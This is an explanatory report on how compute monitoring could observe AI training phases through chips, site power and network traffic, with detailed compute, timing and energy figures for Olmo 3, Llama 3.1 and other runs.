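# Which phases of AI training can be seen by monitoring compute

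## What are the phases of training, and what can an outsider observe?

Compute monitoring means checking how AI developers build and run their models by watching the specialised chips, data centres, electricity and network traffic they use. Most of it is still only proposed. It mainly targets training, the process that turns a neural network from random numbers into a working model. Developers train a model in phases that use different numbers of chips, for different lengths of time and in different patterns, so a method that detects one phase may miss another.

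The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) outlines training as a process in which a network makes mistakes and an algorithm responds by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, called weights or parameters. A language model trains on text, which it reads as tokens (words or fragments of words). The calculation this requires is called compute.

### Why governments might want to see training

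The idea of monitoring compute goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed it for governments that want to know whether companies on their territory follow their rules on AI development, and for countries that want to know whether others are keeping an agreement they have signed. Hardware is useful for both purposes because the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which leaves what Shavit called "a large physical and logistical footprint". Data, algorithms and finished models leave very little trace, since anyone who has a copy can make another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same contrast, noting that chips are physical goods that a government can find, count and withhold, and that few companies can make them.

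Finding the chips does not show what they are used for. Shavit pointed out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data. A government that cannot tell them apart may restrict both. He compared this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material and international inspectors check which. In his design, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, detailed enough for inspectors to test whether a snapshot came from that run. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock.

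Inspectors need to examine fewer chips to catch a larger training run. Shavit calculated how many they would have to examine each year if an owner had 100,000 chips and they wanted a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the number is about 24,300. For a run about thirty times larger, it is 771, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips and a random sample is more likely to include one of them. Shavit acknowledged that the scheme does not cover small-scale training, which includes adapting an existing large model to a harmful purpose.

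### Counting computation

The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. (GPUs, originally graphics processors, are the commonest AI chips.)

For most language models a short rule gives the FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, derive it from the two passes that make up a training step. In the forward pass the model processes a token and makes its prediction, at a cost of about 2 FLOP per parameter. In the backward pass the algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the error, which costs about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and so

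C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule holds for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters at a time, P counts the active ones. The rule ignores some of the work that grows with the length of the text, but the loss is usually small: for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

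Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing the model. It needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2 × P operations, a third as many as in training.

An outsider will rarely know P or D. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines for AI developers and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%. That margin is demanding, since the two methods differed on average by a factor of 1.4 across 23 models that Erben and colleagues examined.

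Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how such a gap arises. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole production process, which almost no developer publishes. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main phase, so the rule gives about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same phase took about 977,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 41% of peak speed, which works out at about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Part of the difference comes from crashes and restarts, which occupied the chips without advancing the training.

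### The pipeline, phase by phase

Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models (Llama 3.1 405B took about 36 times as much compute to train), but its training phases follow the usual order. These figures are for the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before it answers.

| Phase | What goes in | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512, then 1,024 | about 44.5 days |
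| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs | 2 × 512 | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers with written-out reasoning | 4 × 256 | 36 hours |
| Preference optimisation | pairs of better and worse answers | 64 per job | 18 hours of runs, spread over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | problems and prompts whose answers can be scored | up to 1,024; 224 in a later extension | about 5 days; 21 more in the extension |

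Pretraining starts with an untrained network and a huge corpus, in this case mostly web pages, academic PDFs and code. In each step, the chips take a batch of about 8 million tokens, predict each next token, compute the corrections and update the weights. They repeat this nearly 700,000 times. In this setup, called synchronous training, all the chips finish one step before any starts the next. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but does not yet follow instructions well. For the previous Olmo generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) attributes 90–95% of the base model's total training FLOP to pretraining.

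Mid-training continues training the model on better data. The Olmo developers chose mathematics, code, questions with answers and some worked reasoning, ran the phase twice in parallel and merged the two resulting models. Further training on long documents taught the model to handle up to about 65,000 tokens at once. The chips perform the same computation in both stages as in pretraining, so an observer would have trouble telling where one stage ended and the next began.

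Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of prompts with good answers, and the model learns to produce similar answers. The chips again run forward and backward passes, but for a much shorter time. The four groups of 256 chips in the table were running four versions of the same run at the same time, each with different settings.

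Preference optimisation is fine-tuning on comparisons, and much of its work happens before any weights change. Erben and colleagues describe the steps for Tülu 405B, another Allen Institute model, and for the most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model and a pool of other models answer a set of prompts. Another model grades the answers, and the developers pair useful ones with less useful ones. The version of the model from before this phase then computes its probability of giving each answer. All of these steps are inference. The training run comes last and shifts the model towards the preferred answer in each pair.

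In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own training material by attempting problems. Each attempt is called a rollout. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and an update moves the weights towards those that scored well. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which reports measurements of the Olmo 3 project's energy use, divides an RL system into a generator, which produces rollouts, and a trainer, which updates the model from them. It describes the generator as functionally identical to a large-scale service answering users. This matters to outside observers because it means much of an RL run is inference.

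The order in the table applies to the final run, which produces the released model. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and tests, which together are called development compute. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times because theory gives little guidance on the right settings. The extra 21 days of RL came after the model's release.

Pretraining took most of the chip time in this project. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. A monitor that sees only pretraining may therefore miss a growing share of what makes a model capable, even if it sees most of the project's computation.

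### What makes a footprint concentrated

A computing job's footprint is everything about it that someone outside the developer could observe. It is concentrated when it has four properties:

- *Size*: the job uses many chips and a large total of FLOP.
- *Concentration in place*: the chips stand in one building or campus, or a few.
- *Continuity in time*: the job runs for weeks or months without long breaks.
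- *Distinctness*: its physical traces differ from those of other work that the same equipment could be doing.

These do not always occur together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, which covers size and continuity. It counts the chips as one cluster even if they are scattered over many locations, so a job can meet the definition without having a single site to watch. Similarly, serving a popular chatbot takes a great many chips at all hours, but the work can be spread over many data centres.

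Distinctness is the hardest of the four to establish. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that large training runs draw high power for long periods, but that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can too. Power readings alone do not distinguish training from these workloads. Training also has to be distinguished from other AI work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimated in 2024 that inference already used most AI compute, so a training run has to be picked out from many similar machines doing something else. Even a perfectly distinct footprint would show only that training was happening. As Shavit said, whether the model was dangerous would still depend on the code and data.

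### Three places to observe from

What an observer can learn depends on where the observer stands, and so does the amount of cooperation needed.

An outsider can observe chip purchases, buildings, cooling equipment and grid connections. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list satellite and infrared images, customs records, financial data, energy monitoring and whistleblowers as methods that a country can use without the consent of the country it suspects. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI, using only public sources, has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It has identified the buildings for only 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites. This kind of evidence indicates computing capacity, but it does not reveal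 which phase of training is under way or whether the chips are training anything.

An observer at the site boundary can read the power meter and the network links to the outside world. Grid data may show roughly how much power a site uses without the operator's help. Wasil and colleagues think this figure could be used to estimate the FLOP, though probably only precisely enough to detect large violations. More detailed monitoring needs the operator's consent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre's clusters and the internet that would record the traffic for later checking. The operator would have to allow its installation, and both sides would have to trust it. The device would not monitor activity inside individual servers.

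Readings taken *at the chip* are the most detailed. They include telemetry (a chip's reports on its own power, temperature and memory use), measurements from separate sensors, and the data that chips exchange with one another. The owner has to let inspectors into the building to attach equipment or collect records. Baker and colleagues expect that some external devices could be added to existing chips. Functions built into the chip would reveal more, but they require the manufacturer's help and perhaps replacing chips that are not secure enough. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined opponent.

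Proposals for international agreements draw on all three positions. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Seven call for on-site inspectors, six for satellites, five for power monitoring and four for on-chip mechanisms.

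## Why does pretraining need thousands of chips working in step for weeks?

A single H100 chip would have needed about 120 years to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Developers cut this to weeks by dividing the work among many chips, but they cannot divide it into independent jobs. Training consists of hundreds of thousands of small corrections to the model, each building on the one before, and every chip contributes to every correction. The chips therefore have to stay connected and in step until the run ends.

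### One training step

In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a complete copy of the model. A step then has four parts:

1. *Forward pass.* Each chip runs its share of the batch through the model's layers in order. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the resulting predictions were.
2. *Backward pass.* The chip works back from the last layer to the first and calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The result, one number per parameter, is the gradient.
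3. *All-reduce.* Each chip's gradient reflects only its own share of the batch. The chips combine their gradients over the network until all of them hold the same average.
4. *Weight update.* Each chip uses the average to adjust its weights. The copies began the step identical and all receive the same adjustment, so they end it identical.

In its plainest form the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

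where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, n for the number of chips, g₁ to gₙ for their gradients, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the correction. Calculating a gradient requires the current weights. So no chip can begin step t + 1 without the new weights, and the new weights require a gradient from every chip.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the all-reduce that Meta built for its largest clusters. The n participating chips form a ring, and each divides its gradients into n portions. Each chip passes a portion to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that portion and passes the sum on. After n − 1 rounds, each chip holds the finished total for one portion, and the chips share these totals around the ring in another n − 1 rounds. Much of this happens during the backward pass,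 because the gradients for the last layers are ready first and the chips can exchange them while computing the rest.

Each training step takes as long as its slowest chip. Engineers call a slow chip a straggler, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B, notes that a single straggler can hold up thousands of other chips. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) estimated how fast real training jobs would have run without stragglers, and found that stragglers had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. Midday heat also slowed Llama 3's chips slightly, so the speed of the whole run varied by 1–2% over the day.

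A run's iteration cadence is the rate at which it repeats the cycle of computing and communicating. In Olmo 3's pretraining, each chip handled one sequence of 8,192 tokens per step at 1,960 tokens a second, so a step took about 4 seconds. The published batch size and speed of Llama 3.1 405B imply about 6 seconds, and Salpekar and colleagues report about 20 seconds for a model with several trillion parameters. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues point out in *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) that the site draws power as one load because all the chips compute and pause together.

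### Dividing the model among the chips

In data parallelism, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. Large models do not fit in one chip's memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, and each chip used to train it had 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also has to store the gradients and the records that the update rule keeps for each parameter. Developers therefore also split the model across chips, and how they split it determines how close together the chips must be.

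Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer. Several chips each multiply their part of a large table of weights, then combine the partial results before the next layer can begin. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and this exchange happens in every one, on both the forward and backward passes. Because the exchange needs the fastest links, developers usually confine tensor parallelism to the chips of one server. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists nominal link speeds for a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips, with about 956 gigabytes a second per chip inside a server and 100 between servers.

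Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which switch sub-networks called experts on or off for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back in every layer that contains experts. This too happens many times within a step and requires fast links.

Pipeline parallelism works more like an assembly line. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following ones, and each group passes on only its final output. This takes much less communication, so slower links are enough. However, the last group sits idle until the first data reaches it. Developers reduce the waiting by splitting the batch into small pieces and feeding them through one after another.

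Data parallelism can run over slower links than other forms of parallelism because the copies of the model need to synchronize only once per step. Olmo 3 used a variant that splits each copy's weights across 64 chips, which fetch layers from one another as needed. With 16 copies, it used 1,024 chips.

The Llama 3 developers arranged their cluster in this order. Eight chips in a server shared each layer, 16 such groups formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines ran side by side on different data, for a total of 16,384 chips. Distance matters even more on Meta's newer cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that a message between racks took 7 times as long as one within a rack, and a message between buildings took 30 times as long. They kept each copy of the model, which ran on 8,192 chips, inside one building, and let only the all-reduce run between buildings.

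This is the main reason pretraining concentrates in a few places. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips no longer fits in one building, but the buildings they describe are close together and on one network. Methods that exchange updates less often loosen the constraint. The need for fast links also helps define which hardware is worth watching. Shavit left gaming cards out of his monitoring scheme partly because their links to other chips are slower than those of data-centre chips.

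### How long a run takes

Turned round, the chip-based method of counting FLOP gives the length of a run:

T = C / (N × s)

where T is the time in seconds, C the training compute as before, N the number of chips and s the FLOP per second that each chip delivers in practice.

Morrison and colleagues list 1.05 million GPU-hours for pretraining Olmo 3 32B, about 7.5% more than the published schedule implies. An illustrative cluster of 1,024 chips would take 43 days to supply those hours. They list the run at 6 trillion tokens, the size of its data mix. Training on that many tokens would require 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip would have averaged 305 trillion FLOP per second. The developers actually used 5.5 trillion tokens, which lowers the average to about 279 trillion. At the speed that Ettinger and colleagues measured late in the run, 1,024 chips would have finished in 32 days. Slower early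 stretches, along with the crashes and restarts, probably explain most of the gap between 32 and 43 days.

A much larger run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Suppose it ran on 100,000 newer chips that each deliver 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, more than twice what Meta got from its H100s. Together they would perform 10²⁰ operations per second and finish in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. With only 1,000 of these chips, the run would take 32 years.

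Real runs of very different sizes take surprisingly similar amounts of time. *EngGPT2* (2026) documents a small one for comparison.

| Run | Pretraining FLOP | Chips | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 5.5 × 10²² | up to 512 | about 23 days |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 512, then 1,024 | about 44.5 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | up to 16,384 | up to 90 days |
| Worked example | 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 116 days |

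Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 700 times as much compute as training EngGPT2 but only about four times as long, because it used more chips and faster ones. An observer should therefore expect the size of the site to increase much more than the length of the run as training runs use more compute.

### Why runs do not last for years

A developer with few chips could in principle train for longer, but only up to a point. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a rival who starts later with better ones can overtake a run that began too early. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI also fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew by about 1.4 times a year.

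A short calculation reproduces the newer figure. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and the developer settles on chips and methods when the run starts. Starting T years before that date gives T years of computing, but using older chips and methods multiplies the value of each hour by e^(−rT), where r is the rate of improvement. The product T × e^(−rT) is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. So r = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best T is about 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

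The limit is soft. By the same formula, a run of six months or a year achieves about 94% of the best result, while a two-year run achieves less than half. The best length also depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at between twofold and sixfold a year. At sixfold, the best length drops to 5.7 months. Faster progress gives developers reason to run more chips for a shorter time.

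*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post that tested the theory on past runs, found that nearly all the model's upper bounds were consistent with how long those runs had lasted. However, the data did not support the theory's account of how researchers choose a run's length, and two of the theory's assumptions were false. A researcher from Epoch AI replied that the argument still gives a convincing upper bound, but that developers also consider other factors. The estimate is therefore more useful as an upper bound than as a forecast of how long a particular run will take.

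An observer can use the 8.6-month limit on run length to estimate the fewest chips a run would need. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP that lasted the full 8.6 months would need about 44,000 of the fast chips in the example above. Epoch AI projects that, on the current trend, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. It expects that developers may then add chips faster or spread training over more clusters.

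### Why runs do not finish in days

If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, a training run that takes 116 days on 100,000 chips would take about 12 days on a million. The developer can use the extra chips to process more text in each step or split the same text among more chips, but both approaches have limits.

Putting more text into each step's batch means the same data takes fewer steps. The gradient from a batch estimates the best direction for the next correction, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate. *Power Lines* (2025) explains that doubling a small batch halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, without needing more data. As the batch grows, the added text increasingly repeats what is already there. Eventually the run needs far more data and saves hardly any steps. The turning point is the critical batch size, which *Power Lines* defines as D_min /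 S_min, the fewest tokens that could reach the target loss divided by the fewest steps that could.

For a model of 302 million parameters, the critical batch size was about 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. Model size made little difference. If the formula holds at much larger scales, the critical batch size for Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens is about 22 million tokens. The developers used 8 million, so they had some room to train faster. But ten times as much data raises the critical batch size only about threefold, so the number of steps still more than triples. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds that the largest batch the hardware can manage may give a worse result than a smaller one.

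The critical size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured it directly and recommends starting with a small batch and enlarging it as the critical size rises. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. The Llama 3 developers also enlarged the batch during training, from 4 million tokens at the start to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training.

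The alternative is to keep the batch the same and divide it among more chips. When the Llama 3 developers went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, they kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each pipeline received half as much text per step. The chips' useful output fell from 43% of their peak speed to 41%. One doubling loses little, but repeated doublings leave each chip with so little to compute that delays take up most of the step. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls the resulting speed limit the "latency wall". If no step could take less than one second, Olmo 3's roughly 656,000 steps would take at least 7.6 days on any number of chips.

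### Failures, restarts and checkpoints

A run that depends on every chip stops when one of them breaks. *FailBench* (2026), which compares recovery methods, describes failure as routine in frontier training. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Meta showing that a job on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours before something failed, compared with 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 job on 16,000 chips.

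Developers limit the work lost in a failure by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, they replace the broken part, load the latest checkpoint on all the chips and repeat the training steps since it was saved. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work, but each save takes time and puts a heavy load on storage. For Llama 3, each chip saved up to 4 gigabytes, and the combined writes briefly saturated a storage system built from 7,500 servers.

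*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a run that stopped 466 times in 54 days. Maintenance and deliberate changes caused 47 of the stops. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of them. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. It needed significant manual work only three times, because software handled the other restarts. Results at similar scale have since improved. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance kept 9,600 chips productive for 97% of a three-month period. The stops are frequent but short enough that the run still looks almost continuous over weeks.

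Larger clusters make this harder. Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips still spent 95–97% of its time on useful work. For 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and found that a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, partly because reconnecting more chips takes longer. A 10-minute restart would leave only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

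They avoided restarting everything when a chip fails. Only the copy of the model running on that chip drops out, while the other copies keep training. Once repaired, the copy fetches the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins. They tested this once, briefly, on 98,304 H100s in four buildings, with 12 copies of the model. Shutting down one copy and bringing it back halted the whole cluster for about three minutes in total, and in between the other 11 copies ran at full speed. They calculate that this method raises useful time from 44% to 80%.

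The 44% may be too pessimistic. The job on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, with eight chips to a server, the larger cluster would have a failure about every 51 minutes, and it could train 80% of the time even with full restarts. However, neither figure counts the work that a full restart has to repeat.

The choice of method affects how long the largest runs take. In the test, each chip delivered about 450 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on the same cluster would take 262 days without any failures, 327 days if 80% of the time were useful, and 595 days if only 44% were. Epoch AI's estimate of the longest run worth doing is less than half of 595 days.

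## How much compute, energy and power does each phase use?

Morrison and colleagues have published the only stage-by-stage measurement of a full training pipeline. They report that pretraining Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 86% of the final run's chip time and 88% of its energy, while RL took about 8% of the chip time and 6% of the energy. RL probably has a larger share in leading commercial models, but their developers publish too little for outsiders to tell how much larger.

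### Measuring the Olmo 3 pipeline

The Olmo 3 developers trained their models in Texas on H100 chips, in servers of eight. Morrison and colleagues recorded the power draw of each chip at intervals of less than a second. To estimate what the whole data centre used, they multiplied the readings by two factors. The first, 1.74, is an Epoch AI estimate that allows for the rest of the servers and the other computing equipment. The second, 1.2, is the site's power usage effectiveness, meaning all the electricity the data centre uses divided by the part that reaches its computing equipment. It accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Together they give

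P_site = P_chip × 1.74 × 1.2 = 2.088 × P_chip

The table adds up the stages that led to the reasoning model. Its last three columns follow from the published GPU-hours and energy.

| Phase | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) | Share of GPU-hours | Share of energy | Average watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 1,422.7 | 86.3% | 88.2% | 649 |
| Mid-training (two runs) | 29,058 | 40.5 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 668 |
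| Long-context extension | 23,497 | 26.6 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 541 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (two runs) | 18,070 | 24.9 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 659 |
| Preference optimisation | 661 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 362 |
| RL generator | 68,500 | 85.8 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 600 |
| RL trainer | 27,400 | 12.1 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 212 |
| Total | 1,217,473 | 1,613.1 | 100% | 100% | 635 |

Preference optimisation uses very little energy on this scale. At the pretraining rate, a cluster of 1,024 chips would use as much in about 22 minutes, and as much as the whole of RL in about three days.

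### Power per chip

The watts in the table are calculated from energy use and GPU-hours. Pretraining used 1,422,705 kilowatt-hours over 1,050,287 GPU-hours, so the data centre drew an average of 1.355 kilowatts for each chip in use. Dividing by 2.088 gives 649 watts for the chip itself. Morrison and colleagues report 620–649 watts for pretraining, and the lower figure is for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

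Apart from rounding, the other phases also match the reported ranges of 560–660 watts for supervised fine-tuning, 272–361 for preference optimisation and 130–220 for the RL trainer. The accounts are therefore consistent, but this is not independent confirmation, because the energy figures come from the same power readings.

The 600-watt figure for the RL generator is less certain. Morrison and colleagues call it an estimate, and their four generator entries, for two variants of each of two model sizes, all work out at almost exactly 600 watts. Power in every other post-training stage varies from model to model, so they probably assumed this number rather than measuring it. The generator uses most of the RL energy, but even if its chips averaged 500 watts, RL's share of the energy would only fall from 6.1% to 5.2%.

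The RL trainer's energy estimate may be too low for a different reason. The trainer's chips draw little power because they spend about three-quarters of their time waiting for rollouts. The fixed multiplier reduces the estimate for the other computing equipment in proportion, to 157 watts per chip, compared with 480 watts during pretraining. Both phases use the same type of server, and the components other than the chips probably do not use that much less power during RL.

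Average power per chip in pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning differs by no more than 20 watts, as would be expected from phases that do the same kind of computation. An observer who knew only this average could not tell the three phases apart, but could distinguish preference optimisation and the RL trainer from them.

The site's total power depends more on the number of chips than on the difference in power per chip. Pretraining on 1,024 chips draws about 1.39 megawatts, including the rest of the data centre. Olmo 3's later RL extension used 224 chips. If the generator and trainer divided these chips in the same proportion as the GPU-hours in the table, the extension drew about 0.23 megawatts, a sixth as much, although it used only about a quarter less power per chip. At the same averages per chip, a cluster the size of the one in Meta's test, with 98,304 H100s, would draw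 about 133 megawatts for pretraining and 100 for RL.

### RL's share depends on the unit

Laws usually measure compute in FLOP, and by that measure Olmo 3's RL used about 0.5% as much as its pretraining, which took 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 6 operations per parameter per token. Generating the same number of tokens took a third as much, or 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The true share is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out discarded rollouts and the extra computation that long texts require.

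By the same comparison, RL took 7% as much energy and 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. RL therefore performed about one-twentieth as many useful operations per GPU-hour. Any figure for RL compute as a percentage of pretraining compute needs to specify whether it measures chip time or FLOP, because the two percentages can be very different.

RL's share of chip time also depends on what kind of model the developers want. Olmo 3 has an Instruct variant, which answers without reasoning at length first. Its RL took 5,706 GPU-hours, or about 0.5% of the chip time in its final run, compared with 7.9% for the reasoning model. The two variants share the same pretraining, so the difference comes entirely from later training. The reasoning model wrote far longer answers and trained for more steps, and its trainer processed 33 times as many tokens.

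The table may understate how much chip time the reasoning model's RL took. Under the schedule Ettinger and colleagues published, the first RL run and its later extension could together have taken as many as 236,000 GPU-hours, compared with 95,900 in the table. That would raise RL's share of chip time to 17% and lower pretraining's to 77%. The 236,000 figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the first run used 1,024 chips throughout.

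### How large is RL in frontier models?

Pretraining also used to take most of the training compute for frontier models. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute while the EU was drafting its AI Act. This was still true of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training, which combines RL with some fine-tuning, took less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, probably its base model.

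The article estimated that RL for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. During 8,000 RL steps, the model's score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 10% to 71%. A phase that uses a fairly small share of the compute can therefore add a lot of capability.

Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Starting from 10%, RL would catch up with pretraining in roughly four to seven months at those rates. That pace could not have lasted long afterwards, because another year of it would have multiplied compute for reasoning training at least 250-fold, and no company was adding chips nearly that fast. The estimate supports the expectation that RL would become a major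 part of training compute, but it does not show what share RL eventually reached.

A commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that RL and pretraining had almost reached the same scale by the time of xAI's Grok 4, and that the same might be true of OpenAI's GPT-5. This is an outsider's inference, not a figure from either company. The commenter also expected Nvidia's newer servers, which link 72 chips instead of 8, to make RL more efficient relative to pretraining. If so, the gap between RL's share of FLOP and its share of chip time should be narrower on those servers than it was for Olmo 3.

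RL's share can also rise because pretraining shrinks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much as the last, and continuing that trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Transformer concluded that growth in pretraining had paused and would resume once companies had built more data centres.

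### Renewed progress in pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the sample, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, so a lower number means better predictions.

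GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

Most of the recent fall in loss came quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being released almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late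 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. He is also concerned that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could make earlier and later scores hard to compare. That change came well before 2026, so it would not explain the recent acceleration.

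### More compute, or better use of it?

A developer can reduce pretraining loss by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose loss depends only on the product of the two:

L = f(e × C)

where L is the loss, C the training compute in FLOP and e the efficiency of the training method. Ten times as many FLOP then gives the same loss as a method ten times as efficient. Only the first of these requires more chip time and energy on the same hardware. The loss curve alone cannot tell an observer whether OpenAI's pretraining runs have become larger.

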